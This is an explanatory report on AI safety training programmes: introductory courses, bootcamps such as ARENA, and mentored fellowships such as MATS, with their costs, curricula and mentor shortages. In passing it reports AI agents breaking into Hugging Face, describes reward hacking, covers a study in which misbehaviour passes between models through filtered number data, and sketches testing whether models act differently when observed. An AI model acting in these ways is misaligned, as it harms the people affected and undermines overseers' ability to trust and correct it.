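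Slow results did not stop donors from supporting 80,000 Hours, which spent $1.4 million in 2018, but it had been running for years and could point to particular people who had changed careers. A new body would have had only questionnaires and unfinished papers to show when it first needed more money, so the delay probably made the vetting problem worse. AI Safety Camp's founders tried to get around the delay by setting early targets of at least three promising draft papers within six months of the camp and at least three participants in funded research or research jobs within a year.

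### Quality or quantity

All these explanations assume that training more people would have been worthwhile, which some insiders doubted. One, quoted in *RAISE post-mortem*, told the RAISE team that there was already a lot of low-quality research and that the field should hold itself to high standards. Making it easier to reach a research-level understanding would not help with that.

The insider is anonymous, and Alfrink gave only a few sentences of the conversation, so it is hard to tell how common the view was. 80,000 Hours took a similar worry seriously in its review of 2018. More people can make a field harder to coordinate, and the damage could be large if newcomers have worse judgement than existing members. Growth might harm a field even when each new person looks like a good addition. 80,000 Hours doubted that the problem was bad enough to make growth harmful, but it agreed that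 senior people were often scarcer than junior ones.

Peter McCluskey doubted that any course could teach people to create new paradigms. In the discussion that Leong started, he also objected that RAISE seemed to be training people to become typical MIRI researchers. Even if MIRI's approach was right, he argued, MIRI needed unusually good people and would gain little from someone who was struggling to become a typical researcher.

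Richard Ngo found this odd, since the typical MIRI researcher was already very good, and asked whether McCluskey meant that another person of the same standard would bring only minor benefits. McCluskey replied that the worry was about people who were good enough to look like MIRI researchers but unlikely to be more productive than the average one. McCluskey expected MIRI to hire none of RAISE's graduates if it was good at telling strong applicants from weak ones. This only partly answers Ngo, because another average researcher is of little use only if average researchers contribute very little compared with the best, and McCluskey didn't argue for that.

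It may well be true. Habryka, writing about the fund's grant to MIRI, expected the impact of people and projects to be heavy-tailed, with a few accounting for most of the total. But Habryka added that this justifies concentrating money only if one can identify those few in advance. Otherwise, it makes sense to try many and see.

A cheap training programme is one way to try out many people. Suppose a camp costs $25,000 and takes 25 people, and one participant in 50 turns out to be exceptional. Each exceptional person then costs $50,000 to find. In the same round of grants, the Long-Term Future Fund paid $30,000 each to five people for their own research, so $50,000 would be a reasonable price. This estimate leaves out the organisers' and advisers' time, and it assumes that exceptional people can be recognised at the camp.

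That assumption is doubtful. The camp's founders admitted that their format favoured extensions of existing work over new approaches. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, which draws on an independent researcher's interviews with participants, found that they were not especially ambitious and mainly wanted to finish something they could be proud of. They often valued what they learned about themselves more than what they learned about AI. So a camp can help people discover whether research suits them, and a finished project can help them get hired, but McCluskey's paradigm-makers might attend without being noticed.

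MIRI and CFAR were more optimistic about teaching. One of the four aims of their 2019 summer programme was "generative research skill", which included finding a good question and spotting promising leads. Turner's case could support either side. He taught himself from mathematics textbooks, asked for comments in public and began working on important problems long before he had covered the usual background. He did this without a course, as McCluskey would have predicted, but Habryka thought many others should copy his method, which suggests it can be passed on.

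The other reply to the sceptics is that much research does not need a new paradigm. Once someone has defined a problem, a field needs people to try possible solutions. AI Safety Camp looked for projects of this kind, which several people could work on in parallel. The same argument came up in the comments on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay that urged the field to break its problems into parts that academics could solve. One commenter wanted the AI safety community to set an equivalent of the ImageNet challenge, a public contest in image recognition, and leave academics to win it. Another thought that the field needed a few people as good as Paul Christiano far more than it needed many who were merely very good. A third pointed out that researchers had not chosen to lack a paradigm and could not create one just by deciding to.

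The two sides were partly talking about different work. Someone who thinks interpretability or testing models is a well-defined task will see a lot of value in another 20 competent experimenters, while someone who thinks researchers have not yet found the right questions will see little. The insider's remark and McCluskey's objection applied most strongly to a course like RAISE's, which led towards MIRI's kind of mathematics, where few people were needed and the questions were least settled. They applied less to training in the experimental work that many technical researchers do today.

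### Which obstacles were binding

Specialist programmes appeared from 2021, starting with the Cambridge reading course and mentored fellowships such as MATS. Any obstacle that remained when they started was therefore not enough on its own to prevent them.

Most of the obstacles remained. A commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* said the lack of established mentors was one of the main limits on training. People still disagreed about whether the field had a paradigm and whether it needed large numbers of people. Judging applicants was still a burden. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* recounts one person's applications for about 25 jobs, each of which drew hundreds of candidates, and describes the hiring rounds as long and costly. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* complained that employers had no agreed description of a good candidate and so favoured people they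 already knew.

The field and its funding had both grown. McAleese counted about 400 people in 2022, several times RAISE's figure for 2018. After a conference in London in 2021, Alfrink wrote that he had seen "an explosion of initiatives" and that even more money was going unspent than in 2019. Because the two grew together, it is hard to say which mattered more. CFAR and MIRI had also stopped their workshops for programmers in early 2020, which left more room for others.

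Introductory courses probably did not depend on either change. The reading lists existed in 2017, and discussion groups are cheap to run, so a shortage of money or experts does not explain why nobody around Alfrink thought of building a course on them. Fellowships, by contrast, require an income and a mentor for each fellow, and a field of 50 or 100 researchers had few people to spare as mentors. Growth probably removed that obstacle, since some of the people who had entered the field by 2019 were now experienced enough to supervise others.

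## Introductory courses and technical bootcamps

The Cambridge course that Alfrink admired began as a remedy for a reading group that wasn't working. In 2020 the group's meetings were the only regular AI safety activity in the city. Newcomers couldn't follow the papers and didn't come back, while experienced members kept having to explain the same basic ideas. That November Dewi Erwan, an organiser at the local effective altruism group, discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, and Ngo offered to write a syllabus.

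Early in 2021, Ngo and another alignment researcher, Evan Hubinger, tested the course with ten people who ran AI safety groups around the world. Ngo and Hubinger each led a group of five for seven weeks, partly to prepare the participants to lead groups of their own. The organisers opened the next round to anyone online. Erwan expected about 50 applications, but more than 250 arrived. The organisers accepted 168 people and recruited 28 facilitators.

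In 2022 the team founded BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, to work only on courses. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, it taught 400 people that year, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. By December 2026 it had taught 12,000 people, more than half of them in the previous two years. That total includes people who took its courses in AI governance and biosecurity. In an October 2026 interview with Erwan, now its chief executive, BlueDot Impact estimated that two to three thousand people work full time on making AI go well. Most people who have taken its courses therefore don't currently work full time in AI safety.

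BlueDot Impact wants the field to grow from about 2,000 people to 100,000 by 2030. The field would have to more than double every year for about five years, whereas McAleese's counts of technical staff imply growth of about 26% a year.

### From application to next step

Most newcomers start with *AGI Strategy*, a free online course from BlueDot Impact. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

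Getting into these courses is harder than it used to be. In April 2026 BlueDot Impact was rejecting more than half of the applicants to *AGI Strategy* and about three quarters of the applicants to its frontier AI governance course. It thought most of the rejected governance applicants had picked the wrong course, and suggested that anyone who wanted help with corporate compliance look elsewhere. Staff have turned down people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications. Every round, dozens of applicants say their plan is to "apply for fellowships", but staff prefer people who are already going to events, building things or applying for jobs.

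Choosing people with a lot of initiative probably makes for better discussions, but they are also the most likely to enter the field without a course. BlueDot may therefore be reducing its counterfactual effect on each participant, unless the course speeds up their entry a good deal.

Participants in BlueDot Impact's course spend three hours reading and writing, then two hours in a video call with about eight others and a facilitator. They do this once a week for five weeks or every day for five days. The course has five units. The first is about the race between AI companies and includes a session on how to respond to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next three cover what drives AI progress, how AI could cause serious harm and what people might do about it. In the last unit, participants choose a problem to work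 on and make a plan.

People who want to do technical research can go on to a 30-hour course on current safety techniques, then a 30-hour project "sprint" with weekly mentoring. In January 2026 Ivan Wiryadi used the sprint to test a published method for detecting high-stakes conversations with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Wiryadi translated the test conversations into Indonesian and ran the same probes without retraining them. Given one high-stakes conversation and one ordinary one, the probes for one model identified the high-stakes one about 90.5% of the time before translation and 89.6% after. Accuracy fell much more, by 6 to 13%, between the artificial conversations used in training and realistic ones, and Wiryadi concluded that this was the more pressing problem. A beginner could finish the project in a few weeks because the method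 and test data already existed and only the language had to change.

As a final step, staff on the technical course introduce promising participants to hiring managers and people who run fellowships, according to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*. BlueDot also gives small grants. By mid-April 2026 it had made 77, worth just over $50,000 in total, or roughly $650 each on average. Most paid for computing for people testing or training models, typically a few hundred dollars at a time.

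### What a facilitator adds

The readings are free online, so people join a course mainly for the group. In one 2021 course, many participants valued the weekly discussion because it made them do the reading. The course set written exercises too, but facilitators didn't ask about them, and many participants didn't do them.

In the summer of 2022 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, ran ML Safety Scholars, a ten-week online programme in machine learning and safety, mostly for undergraduates. It had too few teaching assistants to lead small groups, so the assistants moved between breakout rooms while students talked among themselves. In some rooms students kept their cameras and microphones off, and anyone who wanted a discussion had nobody to talk to. Thomas Woodside, who managed the programme, decided to hold discussions in future only if each had a designated facilitator.

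Chris Strahle, who leads biosecurity groups for BlueDot Impact, described the work in a guide published in August 2026. Two days before each session, Strahle reminds participants to prepare and has them divide up the exercises so that they don't all bring the same one. Strahle also writes out answers beforehand, which makes it easier to challenge weak answers from participants. When someone has talked for a minute or two, Strahle raises a hand, and if that fails, sums up the point and calls on the next person. Participants who hadn't done the reading used to sit in silently, but they disrupted the session and often came unprepared again, so Strahle now asks them to move to a different session.

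Facilitating these courses doesn't require much knowledge of AI safety. In 2021 the organisers offered new facilitators a one-hour workshop. BlueDot later introduced about eight hours of training over two weeks, which, according to BlueDot Impact's *Why facilitate?*, focused on facilitation skill rather than AI safety. BlueDot now promises an AI safety expert in every discussion, but it teaches too many people to be relying mainly on established researchers. The 3,500 people it taught in 2024 would have made about 440 groups of eight, and McAleese counted only 1,100 people in the whole field in 2025.

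A facilitator who took the course a few months earlier can keep a group on schedule and encourage quieter members to speak. But if all eight participants accept a bad argument, the facilitator may accept it too. Written answers help mainly with questions the facilitator has prepared for, and most of the questions in a good discussion may be ones the facilitator didn't expect.

### Who drops out

About 120 of the 168 people who started the 2021 course attended at least three quarters of the discussions. Feedback ratings were good, but only 83 people gave them, and they were probably more satisfied than the rest.

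ML Safety Scholars required far more time and lost a larger share of its students. Sixty-three graduated and 41 dropped out. Woodside lists several reasons, some of which overlap, including personal, family or health problems (13 students), wanting to spend time on other things (12) and work that was harder or took longer than expected (8). All of them had confirmed that they could spare 30 to 40 hours a week, but many had thought the organisers were exaggerating.

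Another eight had plagiarised. The programme paid a stipend to students who completed their assignments, and at least two seem to have enrolled just to copy the work and collect the money. Woodside still considered the stipend worthwhile, because most graduates said they couldn't have taken part without it.

Woodside also found that neither advanced mathematics nor an earlier online course in machine learning significantly predicted students' grades. This is only weak evidence against RAISE's prerequisites track, because the analysis covered only the 63 students who graduated. Any who struggled for lack of mathematics may already have left.

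### Breadth and depth

The 2021 syllabus was mostly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. By 2024 the alignment course spent a week on each of several lines of research. BlueDot's *Template Session Plans* (2024) for facilitators included sessions on training models with human feedback, supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check, and interpretability. At some point BlueDot dropped agent foundations, the kind of mathematical research associated with MIRI. One organiser who was thinking of starting a more theoretical course thought this was reasonable, since most participants would get little from a single week on the subject.

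BlueDot Impact made a larger change in 2025. In December 2024, OpenAI had announced o3, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and its test scores surprised even experts. BlueDot interviewed more than 50 people in the field and decided that its courses were too narrow. It reorganised them around "defence in depth", the principle of using several independent safety systems, as nuclear reactors do, so that one can fail without causing a disaster. For AI, it proposed five layers: preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting dangerous abilities, constraining what models can do, helping society withstand attacks, and adapting to the economic and political changes that follow.

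This suits an organisation that wants to recruit treaty negotiators and biologists as well as programmers, but it leaves less time for each subject. The 2021 course took about 24.5 hours, with two hours of reading and an hour and a half of discussion in each of seven weeks. *AGI Strategy* takes 25 hours, and its participants also study competition between companies, authoritarianism and biological weapons. Loss of control over AI, the main subject of the 2021 course, is now one of three dangers covered in a single five-hour unit, though the technical problem comes up again in the next unit.

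Lens Academy, a small nonprofit that was testing its own course in early 2026, thinks AI safety courses have become too shallow. It argues that graduates have seen many ideas but often can't explain why alignment is hard or think strategically about what to work on. It blames organisers for measuring exposure, such as whether someone has read an article, rather than understanding. Lens Academy didn't support this claim with test results, and it was promoting an alternative. Still, someone who has spent only a few hours on the subject could easily finish *AGI Strategy* without being able to explain the problem well.

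Lens Academy students read a passage and explain it in their own words, and an AI tutor helps them refine the answer. In *Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant described a six-week version built around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. After each chapter, the participant wrote down everything they could remember without looking back, then noted what had confused them and which claims they doubted, and then answered questions about the argument. The AI tutor commented on their reasoning and explained unfamiliar terms. Each participant had a partner who checked every week that they had done the reading.

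Recalling a text usually helps people remember it better than rereading it does, so the sequence makes sense. The AI tutor might also ease the shortage of knowledgeable facilitators. Lens Academy hopes to bring the cost of each additional student below $10 and to accept everyone who signs up. Volunteers still lead its weekly group meetings.

There is little evidence so far that the course works. The first trial had 20 students, and the enthusiastic account comes from one participant. Teaching from a book with such a firm conclusion is also risky, because students may learn to repeat the argument without finding its weak points. Lens Academy's founder conceded that the book isn't perfect, but thought it made a relatively compelling case for beginners and expected to add other material. Woodside similarly wished that ML Safety Scholars had included more arguments against the risks it taught.

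BlueDot has also started to teach fewer people for longer. From 31 August to 3 September 2026, it brought 24 people to Berkeley for *Context Week*, where they read primary sources, debated assigned positions and drafted memos about their careers. An eight-week residential fellowship in San Francisco, announced in BlueDot Impact's *Programs*, will follow from February 2027, with flights, housing and food included. At 40 hours a week, the fellowship is nearly 13 times as long as *AGI Strategy*. BlueDot can afford to experiment because it has raised $71 million. It has 20 staff, plans to have 50 within a year, and now also funds people who want to start organisations.

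### Universities

Student groups run many introductory courses, often with BlueDot's material. In *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, Landes told organisers that they could use the syllabuses without asking permission. Kairos, a nonprofit, gives the students who run these groups mentoring and money.

These courses tend to be lighter than BlueDot's. Northwestern University's *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* involved an hour of reading and an hour of discussion a week for six weeks, about half the hours of *AGI Strategy*. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) lasted eight weeks and had no work outside the meetings. Without required preparation, nobody arrives unprepared and busy students are more likely to join, but each session covers less.

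A university can ask much more of students when the course counts towards a degree. RAISE had given up on persuading universities to teach AI safety, but in autumn 2026 the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught it at Harvard for the second year running. According to Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026), applicants had to submit an assignment a month before the first lecture, and doing so did not guarantee them a place. Attendance was compulsory, and the lectures covered topics such as cyberattacks, regulation, interpretability and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded.

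### ARENA and the technical bootcamp

Bootcamps teach the programming and machine learning that introductory courses leave out. Redwood Research ran an early one, MLAB, in Berkeley in 2022. The best known today is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which runs in London at a shared office for AI safety organisations.

ARENA selects people who can program, especially in Python, and who seem likely to work on safety rather than on AI in general. Its eighth round had 571 applicants, up from about 370 for the previous round. Applicants filled in a form by early March 2026, took a coding test and then had an interview. Twenty-seven people started in May and 26 finished.

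The organisers say that ARENA is not a true entry-level programme, and the participants' backgrounds support this. Twelve had a doctorate or were working towards one. Eight were already doing AI safety work or had come from a fellowship, and six had secured full-time safety jobs before the course began. They used the bootcamp to fill gaps in their skills.

ARENA lasts five weeks, or four for anyone who skips the first. At the beginning and end, ARENA asked participants to rate their ability in each subject from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert).

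| Week | Subject | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (optional) | Neural networks | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| 2 | Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 3 | Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | Evaluations of language models | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| 5 | A project of the participant's choice | – | – |

The subjects these courses teach have changed with the field. ARENA's second round, in 2023, lasted six weeks and covered training models at scale, but had no separate unit on evaluations. In 2026 ARENA added material on AI control and on newer ways to read a model's internal activity.

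Participants program in pairs, so that one can type while the other checks the code and suggests what to try next. Every evening they fill in a two-minute form that includes a question about how well the day's pairing went. The organisers feed the answers into an algorithm that matches people with the partners they work with best.

On one day, participants build GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Participants write the code for each part themselves and then load the numerical settings OpenAI published. If they have made no mistakes, their model continues a sentence just as the original does.

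The hardest part to get right is attention, which lets the model use earlier words to interpret the current one. For each word, the model computes three lists of 64 numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To work out how relevant word j is to word i, the code multiplies the query of i and the key of j number by number, adds up the results and scales the total:

score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √64

It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes a weighted average of the values. In "The cat slept because it was tired", a high weight from "it" to "cat" would let the model use information about the cat when processing "it". GPT-2 does this 12 times in parallel in each of its 12 layers.

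The weight on every later word has to be zero. If a participant forgets this and trains the model to predict the next word, its scores will be almost perfect because the answer is already in its input. But the model will be useless for writing, where the next word doesn't exist yet. One participant said the day felt like learning months of work in a few hours.

Unlike RAISE in its trial, ARENA asked about skills both before and after the course, but it used participants' own ratings rather than an exam and had no comparison group. Beginners are often poor judges of what they don't know, so ARENA also asked participants at the end whether their first ratings had been accurate. Most thought so, but a significant minority thought they had rated themselves too low at first, which would make the real gains smaller than those in the table.

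On average, participants guessed they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the material alone, about twice the length of the course. One thought the main benefit was that ARENA "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", not that it was faster. Structure and motivation were also the main benefit of the discussion groups in 2021.

Anyone can work through ARENA's exercises free online, and local groups can supply the structure. AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals* describes a course running from November 2026 to March 2027, in which up to 12 people at a time can spend 14 Saturdays on the parts of the ARENA material they need, with an instructor to help. They pay a refundable $300 deposit and submit a code sample instead of taking a test. TARA is another 14-week part-time programme, and its organisers argue in *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* that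 full-time courses abroad shut out skilled people who cannot leave their jobs or families for months.

### What to teach when AI writes the code

Bootcamps spend most of their time on programming, which AI systems now do very well. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* (2026) tells participants in the 30-hour sprint to let AI write all of their code. Vibe-coding means describing what a program should do and accepting the result without studying every line. It argues that 30 hours is too short to learn both engineering and research, so participants should work on research taste. If each experiment takes minutes to set up, they can run more of them and get more practice in choosing the next one. They also have more time to write up their results, which is how they get feedback and find their next opportunity.

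Code written by a model may not carry out the experiment the participant had in mind. BlueDot has participants ask the same model to summarise the code, then keep asking questions until they are confident that the code is right. This will catch some errors, but a model that has misunderstood the experiment may repeat the mistake in its summary, and a fluent explanation can easily convince a participant that faulty code is correct. A safer check is to run the code on a case where the right answer is known, as ARENA's participants do when they compare their GPT-2 with the original.

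For a 2026 feature, Nature interviewed scientists in other fields, from expert programmers to complete beginners. All were impressed by how much AI tools sped up their work, but they also advised caution, and some told alarming stories.

Checking a program takes some of the knowledge needed to write one. If a model gets almost perfect scores, a participant who has written an attention mechanism by hand will be suspicious and know to check whether the model has access to the next word it is supposed to predict. Someone who has only ever asked for finished code may report the scores as a discovery. BlueDot Impact required coding experience for its July 2026 sprint even though it wanted AI to do the coding, and it acknowledges in its advice that writing every line oneself is sometimes appropriate.

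ARENA still tests applicants' programming and has participants build GPT-2, which is worthwhile because it teaches them how the models they will study work. Fluency with particular software libraries used to take weeks to acquire and now deserves less of a course's time. Designing experiments and noticing when a result is too good to be true deserve more, though they are harder to teach in a class of 26.

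## Research fellowships with a mentor

Newcomers learn research much as apprentices learn a trade, by working on a real question, making decisions about it, and hearing from a more experienced researcher when a decision looks wrong. They need this feedback because a research project has no known correct answer to check their work against, whereas ARENA can check a participant's implementation of GPT-2 against the original.

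The hardest decisions are about what to work on, and a skilled programmer who is bad at choosing projects can easily waste months. LASR Labs, a London programme in which small teams write papers, warns applicants that learning to recognise promising projects often takes many years, and that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in importance.

Suppose Ines, now a fellow, wants to know whether a language model behaves better when it can tell someone is testing it. She plans to spend a month comparing 20 models. Her mentor suggests starting with one, which takes two days. The model refuses 70% of harmful requests in obvious tests and 50% in ordinary conversations, and Ines starts writing a paper. Then her mentor reads the requests and notices that the ones in the tests are much blunter. Ines rewrites the requests in the ordinary conversations to match, and the gap shrinks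 to 4 percentage points. With 200 requests of each kind, the standard error is about 5 points, so there may be no effect.

Ines could have read in a textbook that she should compare like with like, and she might still have made the same mistake. After nearly publishing a false result, she will probably check the wording first next time. Her mentor also saved her most of a month by suggesting a smaller experiment. A lecturer couldn't have given her either piece of advice in advance, because both depended on what she was about to do.

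### From the first pitch to the extension

The best-known full-time fellowship is MATS, which began in 2021. Its initials stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, applicants choose one or more tracks (broad research areas) and then streams within them. One or more mentors with their own research agenda lead each stream.

In the stream that a group of Anthropic researchers run together, the mentors begin by pitching projects, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows then have about a week to try some of the projects before submitting their preferences. In the second week, each fellow is assigned a project, and the person who pitched it becomes the primary mentor and has the main role in decisions at its milestones. Other researchers may join as co-mentors. The trial week lets fellows find out before they commit to a project that a data set doesn't exist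 or that an experiment costs ten times what anyone expected.

In another stream, on cybersecurity tests, the mentors assign a direction and the fellow decides how to pursue it. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, mentor and fellow choose a project together, and most fellows work on several. One biosecurity mentor allows almost any project in the area that looks useful and feasible, but offers strategic advice rather than technical help and will not debug code.

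Fellows work 40 hours a week and can expect at least one hour with their mentor. At ARC, two or three hours is fairly common, and most mentors also answer messages between meetings. Even so, one hour is only 2.5% of the working week, so fellows make most of their decisions alone or with each other.

Ines also has a research manager, a member of MATS's staff who meets most fellows and mentors every week. The manager tracks her progress, helps when she is stuck, and reminds her of deadlines and grant applications. A manager can notice that she has spent nine days on a minor bug without being an expert on her subject. If the manager deals with that, she can use her hour with the mentor to ask whether the experiment is worth doing.

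About halfway through, fellows submit a research plan. By then Ines has some early results and about six weeks left, enough to narrow the project but probably not to start another. She presents her work at a symposium in the final week.

Fellows who show promise can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, starting about two weeks after the symposium. More than 80% of those who apply get the extension. They keep their mentors and can work from Berkeley, London or elsewhere. In the Anthropic stream, fellows often need this extra time to finish a paper. Including the original twelve weeks, many fellows therefore work with a mentor for about as long as a master's degree takes.

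### How MATS has grown

MATS had 631 alumni by the autumn of 2026. That is more than half the number of people McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier, though not all of the alumni still work in it. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for the summer 2026 round, the largest until then. MATS added its first autumn round that year so that it could run three rounds a year.

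The pay has gone up too, and the computing budget much faster.

| Round | Length | Stipend | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | $12,000 in total |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | up to $16,000 a month for technical work, $8,000 for other work |

MATS also covers housing, meals and travel in all three rounds. The stipend rises to $7,680 a month for fellows who continue after the winter round.

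A technical fellow in the winter round can spend nearly four times as much on computing each week as one in the MATS summer round a few months earlier. The money pays for larger experiments and probably for the AI agents that now write much of the code. Stipend and computing together can come to about $60,000 for twelve weeks, before housing or staff, which is twice what RAISE requested for a whole year.

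MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*, a guide to the winter round, describes seven tracks. Fellows on the empirical track run experiments on trained models, while those on the theory track study the mathematics and philosophy behind alignment. Policy and governance covers how governments and institutions should oversee AI, and strategy and forecasting covers how AI is likely to develop. Systems security covers protecting the hardware and software that AI runs on, including a model's weights, the numerical settings a thief would need to copy it. The other two tracks, biosecurity and one for people founding organisations, began in autumn 2026.

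### A residency for people with their own agenda

Some researchers already know what they want to study and need a salary, colleagues and uninterrupted time. MATS opened applications for a new Residency in August 2026, and the first residents will start in early 2027. The program, described in *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, will support up to 30 people a year for 6 to 24 months each. Residents will earn $155,000 to $285,000 a year and have no preset limit on computing. If 30 residents stayed for a year each, their salaries alone would cost between $4.7 million and $8.6 million.

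Residents direct their own research but must show progress, usually every 12 weeks. MATS's *How it works* describes a panel of staff and outside advisers that reviews the evidence residents submit. MATS also calls the advisers "a resource, not a line of oversight", which is hard to reconcile with their place on the panel. An adviser comments on a plan the resident has made, whereas in a fellowship the mentor often supplies the plan.

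Applicants choose between three tracks, set out in MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation*:

- Bridge is for experienced people moving into AI safety from another field, such as professors, epidemiologists or cybersecurity specialists. They get an orientation week and help with finding a job afterwards.
- Anchor is a one- to two-year research post for people who already know the field well but have no obvious institution to work in.
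- Incubation is for people who want to start a new line of research, and perhaps an organisation to pursue it. Before they start, they have to write a 90-day plan that says under what conditions they would stop or change course.

Until now, such people have mostly had to choose between arrangements that each lacked something. A fellowship ends after a few months and is designed for people who need a mentor. A grant pays them but doesn't provide colleagues or an engineering team. A doctorate or a postdoctoral post lasts long enough, but many good engineers and policy specialists aren't suited to an academic career. A frontier AI company can offer all the computing power they need but has its own priorities.

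MATS suggests a grant instead for people whose main obstacle is money or computing, and says that Bridge is not for people new to research. Bridge does admit MATS alumni who temporarily cannot join a frontier AI company, so it will also support some trained people while they wait for a job.

Anthropic has a shorter scheme, a residency that cleverhack lists as a paid research placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders.

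### How other programmes differ

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is for people who can't leave a job or a degree. Kairos, the nonprofit that supports student groups, runs it online. SPAR doesn't require research experience. Participants typically work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months. At the lower end, that comes to about 65 hours, less than a MATS fellow works in two weeks.

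SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, about 50% more than in the previous round. It can offer so many partly because it accepts less experienced mentors. According to its *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*, SPAR looks for mentors at about the level of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow who can give 2 to 10 hours a week. In return, mentors get help with their own projects and practice in managing research. Someone who finished a fellowship last year can therefore start learning to supervise on projects where a mistake wastes only a few weeks of part-time work.

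AI Safety Camp now runs online and part time, and no longer ends with a residential stay. It still puts participants in teams. It took applications for its next round in November 2026.

LASR Labs also uses teams, but they work full time in one London office. In the first of 13 weeks, participants study and criticise several possible projects, and the organisers then put them into teams of three or four. Each team works with a supervisor and has the remaining 12 weeks to write and submit a paper. A team can check its work more thoroughly than one person, and the supervisor has to explain each correction only once. Participants have ranged from undergraduates to engineers with ten years at Google.

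Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the five-month Astra Fellowship and pays fellows $8,400 a month. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, fellows in that stream work out a project with their mentor and, as at MATS, meet both the mentor and a research manager every week. A second stream takes people who want to work on strategy and governance.

Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* includes an account by former fellows Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean of how they began a scenario with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that eventually became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how advanced AI might arrive. The project grew beyond the programme, and they went on to found an organisation to do this kind of work. Lifland and Dean are now Astra mentors.

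Frontier AI companies also run fellowships. More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on a question that fits Anthropic's research priorities. Mentors pitch ideas, and each fellow picks one and develops it with the mentor.

In one project, fellows studied what they called subliminal learning. They had a model with a strong preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model developed the same preference, although owls never appeared in the data. Bad behaviour spread in the same way, even after heavy filtering, but only if both models had started from the same base model. This matters because developers often train one model on another's output and might assume that filtering makes it safe. The project is also a good size for a fellowship, since a small team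 can show the effect with one trait and then vary the conditions.

In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows have OpenAI mentors, a stipend and credits for using its models, and may work remotely or at Constellation. They have no access to the company's internal systems, so they can study how a model behaves but not the training that produced that behavior.

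Policy researchers often go to GovAI, a research organisation that runs fellowships in Britain and Washington. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) describes a three-month project for people early in their careers or professionals new to AI governance. The *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026) describes a programme in which fellows chose their own subjects. Choosing a subject is probably easier in policy, where fellows can work from documents and interviews, than in a technical stream where they depend on their mentor's code. GovAI is adding a London track in summer 2027 for people in communications, operations and programme management.

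| Programme | Time | Money for the fellow | What the fellow produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, full time | $6,400 a month, plus housing and computing | research presented at a symposium |
| SPAR | 3 months, part time and remote | unpaid | a project for a demonstration day |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks, full time | £15,000 in total, plus food and flights | a team paper |
| Constellation's Astra | 5 months, full time | $8,400 a month, plus computing | research agreed with the mentor |
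| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | stipend, plus about $15,000 a month for computing | usually a paper or other public work |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | nearly 5 months | stipend, plus credits for its models | a paper, benchmark or data set |
| GovAI | 3 months | stipend | a policy research project |

### Mentors' time

Mentoring a whole cohort of fellows takes few hours in total. If each of the 120 fellows at MATS in summer 2026 had met a mentor for an hour a week over 12 weeks, the meetings would have taken 1,440 hours, less than one person's working year. Mentors also read drafts and answer messages, but even at five hours a week for each fellow, the total would be only about four working years.

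Relatively few people can give useful advice, and the programmes share them. MATS and Astra both list Tomek Korbak of OpenAI and Dave Banerjee, who works on AI policy, as mentors, and both have mentors from Redwood Research. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute leads a stream at MATS and has supervised at LASR Labs. Some of Astra's mentors from OpenAI and Anthropic take part through their own companies' fellowships, which Constellation helps to run. A new fellowship may therefore add places for fellows without adding many mentors.

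Programmes have found several ways to make up for mentors' limited time. LASR Labs assigns one supervisor to each team. A mentor in a MATS stream on pandemic modelling expects a PhD student or postdoctoral researcher to also give the fellow weekly feedback. SPAR accepts less experienced mentors, which helps it offer far more projects. But a mentor who has only recently learned to spot confounded experiments will miss some that a senior researcher would catch, and the fellow may not find out until much later, if at all.

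### What twelve weeks can teach

Ines gets feedback on small decisions within days. If she chooses a poor experiment on Monday, her mentor can tell her so on Thursday, and she can try again the following week. Over twelve weeks, she might go through this a dozen times.

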